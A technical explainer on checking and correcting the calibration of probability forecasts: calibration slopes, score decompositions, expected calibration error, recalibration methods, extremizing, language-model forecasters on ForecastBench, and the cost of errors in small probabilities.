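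The forecasts of 30% and 70% have log-odds of −0.85 and 0.85, and the observed frequencies have log-odds of −2.20 and 2.20, so the slope is 2.20/0.85, or 2.6. In the disease example, the slope is 1.5 after shrinking toward the base rate and 6.9 after shrinking toward 1/2.

Slopes below 1 are a common sign of overfitting. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four models on Covid-19 patients in low- and middle-income countries and found slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37. With a slope of 0.37 and an intercept of zero, patients given a 90% risk would have a true risk of about 69%. The slope also depends on the population. For the model with the best slope, the study's prediction interval for a new country ran from 0.45 to 1.25, so its predictions could be too extreme in one country and slightly too moderate in another.

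A calibration slope of 1 does not establish that a model is calibrated. A model that multiplies everyone's true odds by ten has a slope of 1, and the error appears only in the intercept, which is −2.3. The medical paper *Calibration* therefore uses the slope and intercept together, and calls the condition they test "weak" calibration. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) reviewed 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

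A straight-line fit can also miss errors in the tails. In the earlier example with 2% of labels wrong at random, the slope near 1/2 is only about 1.04, although a true probability of 0.001 becomes 0.021. If most cases have moderate probabilities, the fitted slope will be close to 1 and barely reflect these errors.

The calibration slope is very uncertain when there are few events. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a slope of 0.56 from 160 women, 23 of whom had the condition. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 1.09, so the predicted risks could be far too extreme or slightly too moderate.

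The study's other figures imply that its model overestimated risk, although the study concludes the opposite. The intercept was −1.83, the Brier score was 0.250, and the expected calibration error (explained below) was 0.341. If the average forecast had been below the observed rate of 14.7%, the expected calibration error could not have exceeded 0.294. All three figures would fit a model that gave most of the women a risk of about 50%. So probabilities can be much too close to 1/2 even when the slope is below 1, because the slope describes only the forecasts' spread around their own centre.

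### Splitting a score into its parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Let p be a stated probability, f the frequency of the event among the cases assigned p, and ȳ the base rate. Miscalibration is the average of (p − f)² over all forecasts, discrimination is the average of (f − ȳ)², and uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), the score from always forecasting the base rate.

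Consider two models that forecast the same 100 cases, 50 of which are events. Each model gives 30% to half of the cases and 70% to the other half:

| | Events among the 50 cases given 30% | Events among the 50 cases given 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk model | 5 | 45 |
| Uninformed model | 15 | 35 |

The shrunk model has a miscalibration of 0.2² = 0.04 and a discrimination of 0.4² = 0.16. The uninformed model's forecasts match the frequencies, so its miscalibration is zero, and its discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04.

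| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk model | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Uninformed model | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Recalibration can repair only the shrunk model, although the two models' forecasts are equally moderate and an analyst who suspected that the cases were more predictable might call both over-smoothed. Replacing the shrunk model's 30% with 10% and its 70% with 90% removes the miscalibration and lowers its Brier score to 0.09. The uninformed model is already calibrated, so improving it requires better inputs or a better way of using the ones it has.

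*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split to strictly proper scores in general, including for events with more than two outcomes. Under the log score, the shrunk model's total is 0.116 (reliability) − 0.368 (resolution) + 0.693 (uncertainty) = 0.441.

The solar flare forecasts from Korea and Dublin, which had almost the same error rate, provide a real example. Dimitriadis and colleagues split their Brier scores, with an uncertainty of 0.211:

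| | Error rate | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score without miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 27.3% | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| Dublin | 27.5% | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

The Korean forecasts were fairly well calibrated but separated flare days from other days less well. The Dublin forecasts contained more information, but their probabilities were generally too high. (The paper calls this overprediction in one place and underprediction in another, but it describes the curve as below the diagonal, which means flares were rarer than forecast.) Recalibration could therefore reverse the ranking. The figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic, because the analysts estimated the miscalibration from the same outcomes they used for scoring.

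### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They divide the probability scale into bins, often ten of equal width, and take the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For models with several classes, researchers usually take only the probability of the predicted class and compare it with accuracy.

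With ten bins, the shrunk model above has an ECE of 0.2 and the uninformed model has an ECE of 0. However, the shrunk model has the better Brier score and is right on 90% of cases, compared with 70% for the uninformed model.

The result also depends on the bins. In the disease example, shrinking the probabilities halfway to the base rate gives forecasts of 11.5% for high-risk patients and 1.5% for the rest. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, and the expected gaps give an ECE of 0.0095. With five, both groups fall in the first bin, where the average forecast and the expected frequency are both 2%, so the expected gap is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide opposite errors within a bin in this way.

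More bins reduce the cancellation but add noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 cases probabilities close to 50%. Chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.04 if all the cases are in one bin, and about 0.12 if they are spread evenly over ten narrow bins. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes that this bias depends strongly on the number of bins.

The choice of bins can noticeably change the ECE even on a large test. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly stated confidences such as 90, 95 or 100, so moving a bin's edge could move a large share of the answers into a different bin. Some findings hold regardless of the number of bins. For example, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of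 models that identify clinical conditions, found much larger errors for patients with a condition than for those without it.

Even with suitable bins, the average can hide errors that matter. The ECE in the disease example is only 0.0095, despite the large error for every high-risk patient. Similarly, if every case has a true probability of 0.001 and the model predicts 0.01, the ECE is only 0.009.

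The ECE also changes with the mix of cases. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, simulated a model whose log-odds were always five times too large. This model correctly gives 50% when the true probability is 50%, but gives 92% when the true probability is 62%. Its ECE therefore rose and fell as the researchers shifted the inputs, although its calibration slope would be 0.2 throughout.

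A useless forecast can have an ECE near zero. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic compared neural networks that classify images with a model that gave every class the same probability for every image:

| | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes): ResNet network | 93.6% | 0.355 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10: equal probabilities | 10.0% | 2.303 | 0.000 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes): ResNet network | 80.4% | 0.938 | 0.316 |
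| ImageNet: equal probabilities | 0.1% | 6.908 | 0.003 |

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic propose another measure of calibration that was more stable when the inputs shifted. It also ranks the equal-probability model first, which is correct because that model is calibrated. The only problem is treating calibration as a measure of overall quality. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) recommends strictly proper scores for that purpose.

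Minimising calibration error alone can make a model worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a recalibration method that an earlier study had rated best by a version of the ECE. On CIFAR-10, averaged over seven networks, the method cut miscalibration by a factor of seven. But it more than doubled the Brier score and raised the classification error rate from 4.9% to 11.0%, because it discarded much of the information that separated the classes.

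Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, found a similar conflict between interpretable models. The study replaced random forests with short lists of if-then rules, each with its own probability, and compared several methods on 23 data sets. RCProb is the study's own method. The Brier scores here are on the original scale from 0 to 2:

| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
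| DefragTrees | 0.040 | 0.351 | 0.656 | 3 |
| RCProb | 0.062 | 0.210 | 0.443 | 20 |
| inTrees | 0.068 | 0.252 | 0.721 | 15 |
| Single decision tree | 0.075 | 0.226 | 1.684 | 28 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 0.090 | 0.228 | 1.900 | 36 |

DefragTrees had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score, and its log loss was about 50% higher than RCProb's. It was also a much worse classifier than the others. The likely reason is that its three rules allow only about three different forecasts. Each forecast covers many cases, so the frequency of the outcome among them is easy to estimate, but those cases may have very different true probabilities.

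DefragTrees still had a lower log loss than the other three methods, which were more prone to confident errors that log loss penalizes heavily. For example, 73% of the RuleCOSI+ rules had a probability of exactly 100%. Obregon set a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ on probabilities, so a wrong forecast of 100% had a penalty of 34.5, and such errors on 5.5% of cases would alone produce a log loss of 1.9.

### Letting the data choose the bins

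In an earlier paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw reliability diagrams without hand-chosen bins. They assume only that the chance of the event never falls as the forecast rises, and use isotonic regression to find the best-fitting curve with that property. A simple algorithm computes it.

Suppose six forecasts, in increasing order, are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth outcome, so the algorithm averages the second, third and fourth outcomes and gets 1/3. The values are now 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. The algorithm stops because they never decrease. Each run of equal values is a bin.

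The fitted values also give a new way to split the score. Miscalibration is the Brier score of the original forecasts minus that of the fitted values, here 0.183 − 0.111 = 0.072. It cannot be negative, and the same calculation works for any proper score. With only six cases, though, most of this difference could be noise, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually appear somewhat miscalibrated.

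Dimitriadis and colleagues tested the method on rain forecasts for 86 days in Niamey, Niger. One forecasting system's diagram changed drastically depending on whether it used 9, 10 or 11 equal bins. For a leading European weather model, the isotonic curve showed rain on 48% of the days with forecasts between 40% and 81%, and on 12.5% of those with forecasts between 17% and 38%. The European model's Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant base-rate forecast. But its discrimination was the second best of the four systems, and without its miscalibration it would have scored 0.200.

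An analyst can add a consistency band to judge whether a departure from the diagonal is more than chance. The analyst treats every forecast as correct, simulates new outcomes from those probabilities, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. At each forecast value, a 90% band contains 90% of the refitted values. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) also uses such bands for other kinds of forecast. The bands are calculated as if the cases were independent, which successive days of weather may not be.

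The isotonic method needs a lot of data when nearly every forecast is different. Halving the error in the curve then takes about eight times as many cases, rather than the four times needed with only a few distinct forecasts.

### Differences hidden behind a shared forecast

A reliability diagram cannot show differences between cases that receive the same forecast. In the example of 100 cases, the uninformed model forecasts 30% for half of them. Suppose three quarters of these cases have a true probability of 10% and the other quarter 90%. Their average probability is 30%, so the model is calibrated, but its forecast is wrong for every one of them.

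Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call the resulting cost the grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a forecast. They split the expected score as follows:

expected score = miscalibration + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The irreducible loss is the score that the true probabilities would get. If the cases given 70% mirror those given 30%, the uninformed model has a miscalibration of 0, a grouping loss of 0.12 and an irreducible loss of 0.09, for a total of 0.21. Murphy's split can't separate the grouping loss from the irreducible loss, because it uses only the forecasts and outcomes, not the inputs.

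Smoothing can cause either miscalibration or grouping loss. If a method moves every true probability 80% of the way to 1/2, different true probabilities still get different forecasts, so a recalibration curve can recover the true probabilities. But if a method averages over such broad neighbourhoods that cases with different true probabilities get the same forecast, no recalibration curve can separate those cases.

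Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, describe the grouping loss as information lost when a model reduces its inputs to one forecast. In their example, half of the cases have a true probability of 90% and half 10%, and the model always predicts 50%. Its miscalibration is zero, but its Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.16 is grouping loss and the remaining 0.09 is irreducible loss. They conclude that recalibration can reduce only miscalibration. Reducing the grouping loss requires a model that keeps more of the information in its inputs, and reducing the irreducible loss requires better inputs.

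The grouping loss is hard to measure because the true probabilities are unknown. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates a lower bound by using the inputs to split cases with the same forecast into groups. If the cases given 70% split into two equal groups, and the event occurs in 60% of one and 80% of the other, the grouping loss among them is at least 0.1² = 0.01. The calculation has to correct for sampling noise and for bins that combine slightly different forecasts, since both can create apparent differences between groups.

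Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in neural networks for images and text, especially when the test data differed from the training data. They also showed that a calibrated classifier with the highest possible accuracy can still give probabilities far from the true ones. A low estimate of grouping loss does not rule this out, because dividing the cases another way might reveal more of it.

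### Checking probabilities near 0

For rare events, an ordinary reliability diagram puts most of the forecasts into a tiny corner. On a log-odds scale, probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are at −2.2, −4.6 and −6.9, so tenfold errors are easy to see. Calibrated forecasts still lie on the diagonal. An analyst can draw the plot in four steps:

1. Before looking at the outcomes, group forecasts that are within a small factor of one another, such as two or three.
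2. Place each group horizontally at the log-odds of its average forecast.
3. Calculate a 95% binomial interval for the event's frequency, convert both ends to log-odds and draw a vertical bar between them.
4. If a group has no events, draw the bar from its upper end down to the edge of the plot, without a point, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity.

Here is an invented example with 7,000 cases:

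| Average forecast | Cases | Expected events | Observed events | 95% interval for the frequency | Forecast in log-odds | Interval in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 to 0.0009 | −7.6 | below −7.0 |
| 0.003 | 2,000 | 6 | 1 | 0.00001 to 0.0028 | −5.8 | −11.3 to −5.9 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 8 | 0.0035 to 0.0157 | −3.9 | −5.7 to −4.1 |

The forecasts of 0.02 and 0.003 are above their intervals, which suggests that they are too high. The interval for the lowest group includes its forecast of 0.0005, so the check shows no error there. But that interval also includes every smaller probability, so the true frequency could be a hundred times lower than the forecast. If the forecast were right, a group of this size would still have no events about 14% of the time.

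With no events in n cases, the upper end of the interval is about 3.7/n. The analyst would need about 3,700 cases without an event to conclude that a forecast of 0.001 was too high. Isotonic regression has the same limit. Its curve is zero for every forecast below the lowest one followed by an event, but the event could still occur in those cases.

Combining the groups gives stronger evidence about whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. The forecasts in the table imply 28 events but only 9 happened, which would be very unlikely if the forecasts were right. However, the combined figures cannot show which forecasts are wrong or how small the lowest probabilities should be. With ten equal-width bins, all 7,000 cases would be in the first bin, and the ECE would be only 0.0027 even though the forecasts imply about three times as many events as occurred.

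## Correcting probabilities that are too moderate

When a calibration check shows that a model's forecasts are too moderate, an analyst can often correct them without retraining the model. Recalibration adjusts each forecast using a curve fitted to earlier forecasts and their outcomes. Recalibration methods differ mainly in the shapes of curve they allow.

### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

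John Platt proposed Platt scaling in 1999 for support vector machines. It produces S-shaped curves like the one behind the crab classifier's probabilities. To apply it to a model that already gives probabilities, the analyst estimates the calibration intercept a and slope b, as in a calibration check, then calculates a + b × log-odds for each new forecast and converts the result to a probability.

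Temperature scaling drops the intercept and fits only the factor b. A factor above 1 moves every forecast away from 1/2, and a factor below 1 moves it closer. Machine learning papers usually divide by a "temperature" T, which is 1/b.

Isotonic regression can fit any step curve that never falls. It fits the curve with the averaging algorithm from the section on calibration checks, then replaces each new forecast with the curve's height at that forecast.

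All three methods must be fitted on cases that were not used to train the model. A boosted model that classifies every training case correctly looks too moderate on those cases, however extreme its forecasts are, so the fitted factor would grow without limit.

The more the curve can bend, the more data it takes to fit. In the earlier example, events given 30% happened 10% of the time and those given 70% happened 90% of the time, so the right factor is 2.6. With 100 cases, its standard error is about 0.4, and the corrected value for the 30% forecasts would typically land between 7% and 13%. Platt scaling needs more data because it estimates a second number, and isotonic regression needs more still because it estimates the height of every step.

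The intercept matters when the probabilities have shrunk toward something other than 1/2. In the example of a disease with a base rate of 2%, shrinking halfway to the base rate gave high-risk patients 11.5% instead of 21% and everyone else 1.5% instead of 1%. With plenty of data, fitting Platt scaling gives a = 1.8 and b = 1.5, which restores both true values. Temperature scaling can only move both forecasts away from 1/2 or both toward it. Its best factor is 1.04, which lowers the high-risk patients' probability to 10.7%, farther from the true 21%.

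Some errors do not fit either formula. If 2% of a model's training labels are wrong at random, a true probability of 0.1% becomes 2.1%, and one of 30% becomes 30.8%. Correcting the first requires multiplying its log-odds by 1.8, while the second requires a factor of only 1.05. Isotonic regression could learn this varying correction, given enough correctly labelled cases.

### Effects on accuracy and on small probabilities

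Multiplying log-odds by a positive factor does not change their sign, so no forecast crosses 1/2 and accuracy at that threshold stays the same. Model B from the earlier comparison gave 60% and 40% where the true probabilities were 98% and 2%. A factor of 9.6 corrects both. The model's accuracy is 98% before and after the correction, but its expected Brier score falls from 0.164 to 0.020 and its expected log score from 0.519 to 0.098.

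Platt scaling can change predicted classes if its intercept is not zero. In the disease example, the corrected probability is above 1/2 when the original forecast is above 24%.

The methods disagree most about small probabilities, where events are scarce. Here are the three corrections fitted to the invented data on 7,000 cases from the previous section:

| Original forecast | Events observed | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
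|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 in 1,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0081 | 0.0080 |
| 0.003 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0005 | 0 in 4,000 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 | 0 |

For the lowest group, temperature scaling gives a probability of about one in 15,000 and Platt scaling gives one in 41,000. The 4,000 cases are too few to show which is closer to the true probability. Both methods extend a line fitted mostly to the larger forecasts. Isotonic regression gives zero because the group had no events.

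### Why averages are too moderate

Combining forecasts can also produce one that is too moderate. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that an average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated and is too moderate.

Suppose two forecasters predict an event that happens half the time. Each has a different clue that is right 70% of the time, and the clues' errors are independent. Each forecaster gives a probability of 70% or 30%, depending on the clue, and is calibrated.

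| Forecasts | Average | True probability given both clues |
|---|---|---|
| Both 70% | 70% | 84% |
| One 70%, one 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 30% | 30% | 16% |

Both clues point to the event with probability 0.7² = 0.49 if it happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not. When both point to it, the true probability is therefore 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. Averaging does not account for two separate clues being stronger evidence than one.

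The general argument needs only variances. For a calibrated forecast, the covariance with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance. If we fit a straight line to outcomes against the average of two such forecasts, its slope is therefore

slope = (average of the two variances)/(variance of the average)

When two forecasts differ, the variance of their average is always below the average of their variances, so the slope is above 1. In the example, the slope is 0.04/0.0232, or about 1.7.

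Moving the average back toward 0 or 1 is called extremizing. If the clues are independent and the base rate is 1/2, its log-odds should be multiplied by exactly 2. If both forecasters had looked at the same clue, the average would already be correct. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) relates the right amount of extremizing to how much the forecasters' information overlaps. It tested ways of combining forecasts from 44 superforecasters on 123 events, 23 of which occurred.

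Those forecasts came from a geopolitical tournament run for the US intelligence research agency IARPA, where extremizing became common. In 2014 Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons to extremize. People who know they are missing information sensibly stay closer to 50%, although the group as a whole may have that information. Random error also moves an average toward 50%, because a forecast near 100% can be off by much more downward than upward. A median largely avoids this second effect. The same year, Satopää and colleagues tested a rule that averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by one fitted number. On 69 events with more than 1,300 forecasters, it beat several standard ways of combining forecasts.

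Extremizing around 1/2 can go wrong when events are rare. Suppose the base rate is 2% and two forecasters with independent clues both say 10%. Each clue has raised the odds by a factor of 5.4, so together they imply a probability of 38%. Some forecasters extremize by multiplying the log-odds of the average forecast by 1.73, which here would lower the probability from 10% to 2.2%. The formula treats any forecast below 1/2 as evidence against the event, but both of these forecasts are strong evidence for it because they are five times the base rate.

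### Language models that hedge

The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, applies this kind of correction to a language model. Ten copies of the model search the news and forecast independently, a supervising model looks into their disagreements, and a final step multiplies the log-odds by √3, about 1.73. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) say in *AIA Forecaster* that language models give probabilities too close to 1/2, probably because they are trained on human ratings. For example, one model calculated a 98% chance that a swimming world record would survive another month, then lowered it to 97% to allow for unknown risks.

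The factor comes from theoretical work on combining forecasts by Neyman and Roughgarden, and the team chose it to avoid fitting to the test questions. The correction is

corrected p = p^√3/(p^√3 + (1 − p)^√3)

A forecast of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.847. Multiplying these by √3 gives 1.468, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81. A forecast of 0.02 has log-odds of −3.89, and multiplying these by √3 gives −6.74, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0012.

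| Original | Corrected | Expected Brier gain if the corrected value is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.006 |
| 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.0004 |

The gains are symmetric around 1/2, so a forecast of 0.30 gains as much as one of 0.70. Consistent with this table, Alur and colleagues found the largest improvements for forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, followed by those between 0.2 and 0.4. The correction barely moves forecasts near 1/2, and forecasts near 0 or 1 have little left to gain on the Brier score.

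Several corrections were tested on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about future events. The plain average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140.

| | Fixed factor of √3 | Fitted to the same questions | Fitted to another question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the average | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Average log-odds, multiplied | 0.1085 | – | – |
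| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

The middle column shows the scores when the curve used for each question was fitted to the other questions. The fixed factor did nearly as well as one fitted to these questions and better than one fitted to another question set. Isotonic regression lost most of its gain when its curve was fitted to another question set.

The fall from 0.1140 to 0.1076 may overstate the correction's effect. The complete system also scored 0.1076, and the supervising model alone reduced the score to 0.1125. If the table's figure includes the supervising model's effect, the correction accounts for about 0.005 of the improvement, not 0.0064.

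It is also unclear how much of the moderation came from the language model and how much from averaging. Superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions also improved when extremized, with a best factor of 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the system. Language models are therefore not the only source of moderation, although we would expect the system's larger factor if its model hedged as well. The survey data also fit Baron's point about random error. The gap between the scores of the median and mean forecasts was larger for the general public (0.1450 and 0.1586) than for superforecasters (0.1110 and 0.1123), whose individual errors are presumably smaller.

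### Where the same correction failed

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory and MIT, found no benefit from applying the √3 correction to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The paper did not test whether this rise could be due to chance, but the correction clearly did not produce the 6% improvement that a developer might have expected from the earlier result.

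One likely reason is that the correction went to single forecasts instead of averages. The paper describes the input as an average in one place, but the uncorrected score of 0.1517 matches its single runs, and an average of ten runs scored 0.1417. A single run contains random error, which a factor above 1 enlarges. Suppose the true probability is 81%, and a model says 50% on half of its runs and 90% on the other half:

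| | Excess Brier score before | After multiplying log-odds by √3 |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| The average of many runs, 70% | 0.013 | 0 |

The correction that makes the average perfect also makes the single runs worse. In the paper's consistency tests, it enlarges errors in the same way. If a model gives 60% to both a statement and its opposite, the probabilities add up to 20 points too much. The correction raises each probability to 67% and the excess to 34 points. In the experiment, the average squared error of such sums rose from 0.047 to 0.076.

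How much the correction helps also depends on the language model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that fitted Platt scaling gave small gains for Kimi K2.5 but no clear gain for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi's gain was only half as large when the model was given the market's or crowd's forecast, which already supplies a reasonable probability.

Even models with similar scores may need different corrections. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight models the same 287 questions and search tools. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had Brier scores of about 0.173 and 0.181, but their expected calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. Expected calibration error does not give the direction of the errors, so a developer would need a reliability diagram before choosing a correction factor.

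Whether stretching the forecasts helps also depends on the questions. Moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.81 improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, which is the midpoint of the two forecasts. Wang and colleagues found that on about a quarter of their questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 1/2. In one case, every published box-office forecast had overestimated a film's opening, and searching only led the models to that mistaken consensus. Stretching makes the forecasts worse if a question set contains many cases like this. A developer should therefore fit the factor to recent questions of the same kind, using the same model and method of averaging, and check it on questions left out of the fit.

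### Training on a proper score

Developers can also train a forecasting model directly on a proper score. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this way, giving it GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for groups of related questions. About a third of its training loss was the Brier score. The rest penalized contradictions between forecasts and large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

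The trained model lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375. Without the penalty for contradictions, the score was almost the same (0.1370). When the model was given the questions and probabilities but not the reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from weighing the evidence again, which a recalibration curve cannot do. The paper does not report calibration, so we can't tell whether the new probabilities also matched observed frequencies better. The trained model's advantage over averaging ten forecasts was small enough to be due to chance.

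Training for calibration does not supply missing information either. Wang and colleagues tested two models trained to give calibrated probabilities, JEV and StartLux-Decision, which answered without searching. Both scored about the same as a constant forecast of 1/2.

### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions come from forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.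 On a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of superforecasters.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty between old and new questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and updated little, although research has found that teams do better. And some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered largely from data.

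Good Judgment's other main objection, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, is that AI systems may be copying market prices. It quotes the institute's own finding that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of August 2026 and found none that clearly beat the price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

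Other evidence suggests that copying does not explain everything. Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, and six of their eight models still scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market on ForecastBench's 100-point scale, although on only 54 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in that summer's contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. The difference was far from significant, and in the second quarter of 2025 it had been 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. It is still unclear how far this extends to other kinds of questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

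These comparisons say little about small probabilities. ForecastBench ranks forecasters by the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score))

On the index, a constant forecast of 1/2 scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The index differs from the percentage of correct answers. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that does not is right every time but scores only 51.

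The Forecasting Research Institute first called the index strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. The institute accepted a reader's correction that on a single question the index reduces to absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. Over many questions that reward nearly disappears, because the index averages the squared errors before taking the square root.

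Like the Brier score, the index barely penalizes large relative errors in probabilities near 0. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.10 over 1,000 questions, for an index of 68.4, and 100 of the questions have a true probability of 2%. If the √3 correction wrongly lowered those 100 forecasts from 2% to 0.12%, the expected index would fall by only about 0.006 points, but the expected log loss on those 100 questions would rise by 39%. A correction can therefore raise a system's ranking by improving its moderate forecasts while making its small probabilities much worse.

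An error in the other direction is just as hard to see. Murphy's system never submits a probability below 2%. If the true probability on those 100 questions were 0.1%, this floor would be twenty times too high, but it would again worsen the score by only about 0.006 points.

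## Decisions that depend on small probabilities

An error that hardly affects a forecaster's Brier Index can still be expensive for someone who has to act on the forecast.

### When acting is worth the cost

Suppose a bank can check a card payment for fraud at a cost of €1. If it skips the check and the payment is fraudulent, it loses €500. With a true probability of fraud η, skipping the check has an expected loss of €500 × η, while checking costs €1 either way. Checking is therefore cheaper when η is above 1/500, or 0.002. In general, if acting costs C and avoids a loss of L, it pays to act when

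η > C/L

Flores and colleagues trace this cost model to Angstrom. A false alarm costs C and a miss costs L − C more than acting would have, so C/L is the threshold c from the earlier sections. L includes only the loss that acting prevents. If checks caught only half of all fraud, L would be €250 and the threshold would be 0.004.

Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments, of which about 65 are fraudulent. We can compare the true probabilities with those from two over-smoothed models. The first moves every probability halfway to the base rate of 0.065%. The second was trained on data in which 0.2% of the labels were wrong at random, which moves every probability slightly toward 1/2.

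| Payments | True probability | Halfway to the base rate | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.22% |
| 9,000 | 0.30% | 0.18% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 2.00% | 1.03% | 2.19% |

If the bank checks every payment with a stated probability above 0.2%, these are its expected costs:

| | Payments checked | Cost of checks | Frauds missed | Loss from fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
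| True probabilities | 10,000 | €10,000 | 18 | €9,000 | €19,000 |
| Halfway to the base rate | 1,000 | €1,000 | 45 | €22,500 | €23,500 |
| Wrong labels | 100,000 | €100,000 | 0 | €0 | €100,000 |
| No model, no checks | 0 | €0 | 65 | €32,500 | €32,500 |

At a threshold of 1/2, all three models predict "no fraud" for every payment and have an expected accuracy of 99.935%. The expected Brier score is only 0.2% higher for the first over-smoothed model than for the true probabilities, and 0.6% higher for the second. Yet the first model costs the bank an extra €4,500, all of it from the 9,000 medium-risk payments that fell below the bank's lower decision threshold. The second model is much worse than having no model, although only one label in 500 was wrong. Both models still rank the payments correctly, so the bank could fix them by recalibrating them on correctly labelled data.

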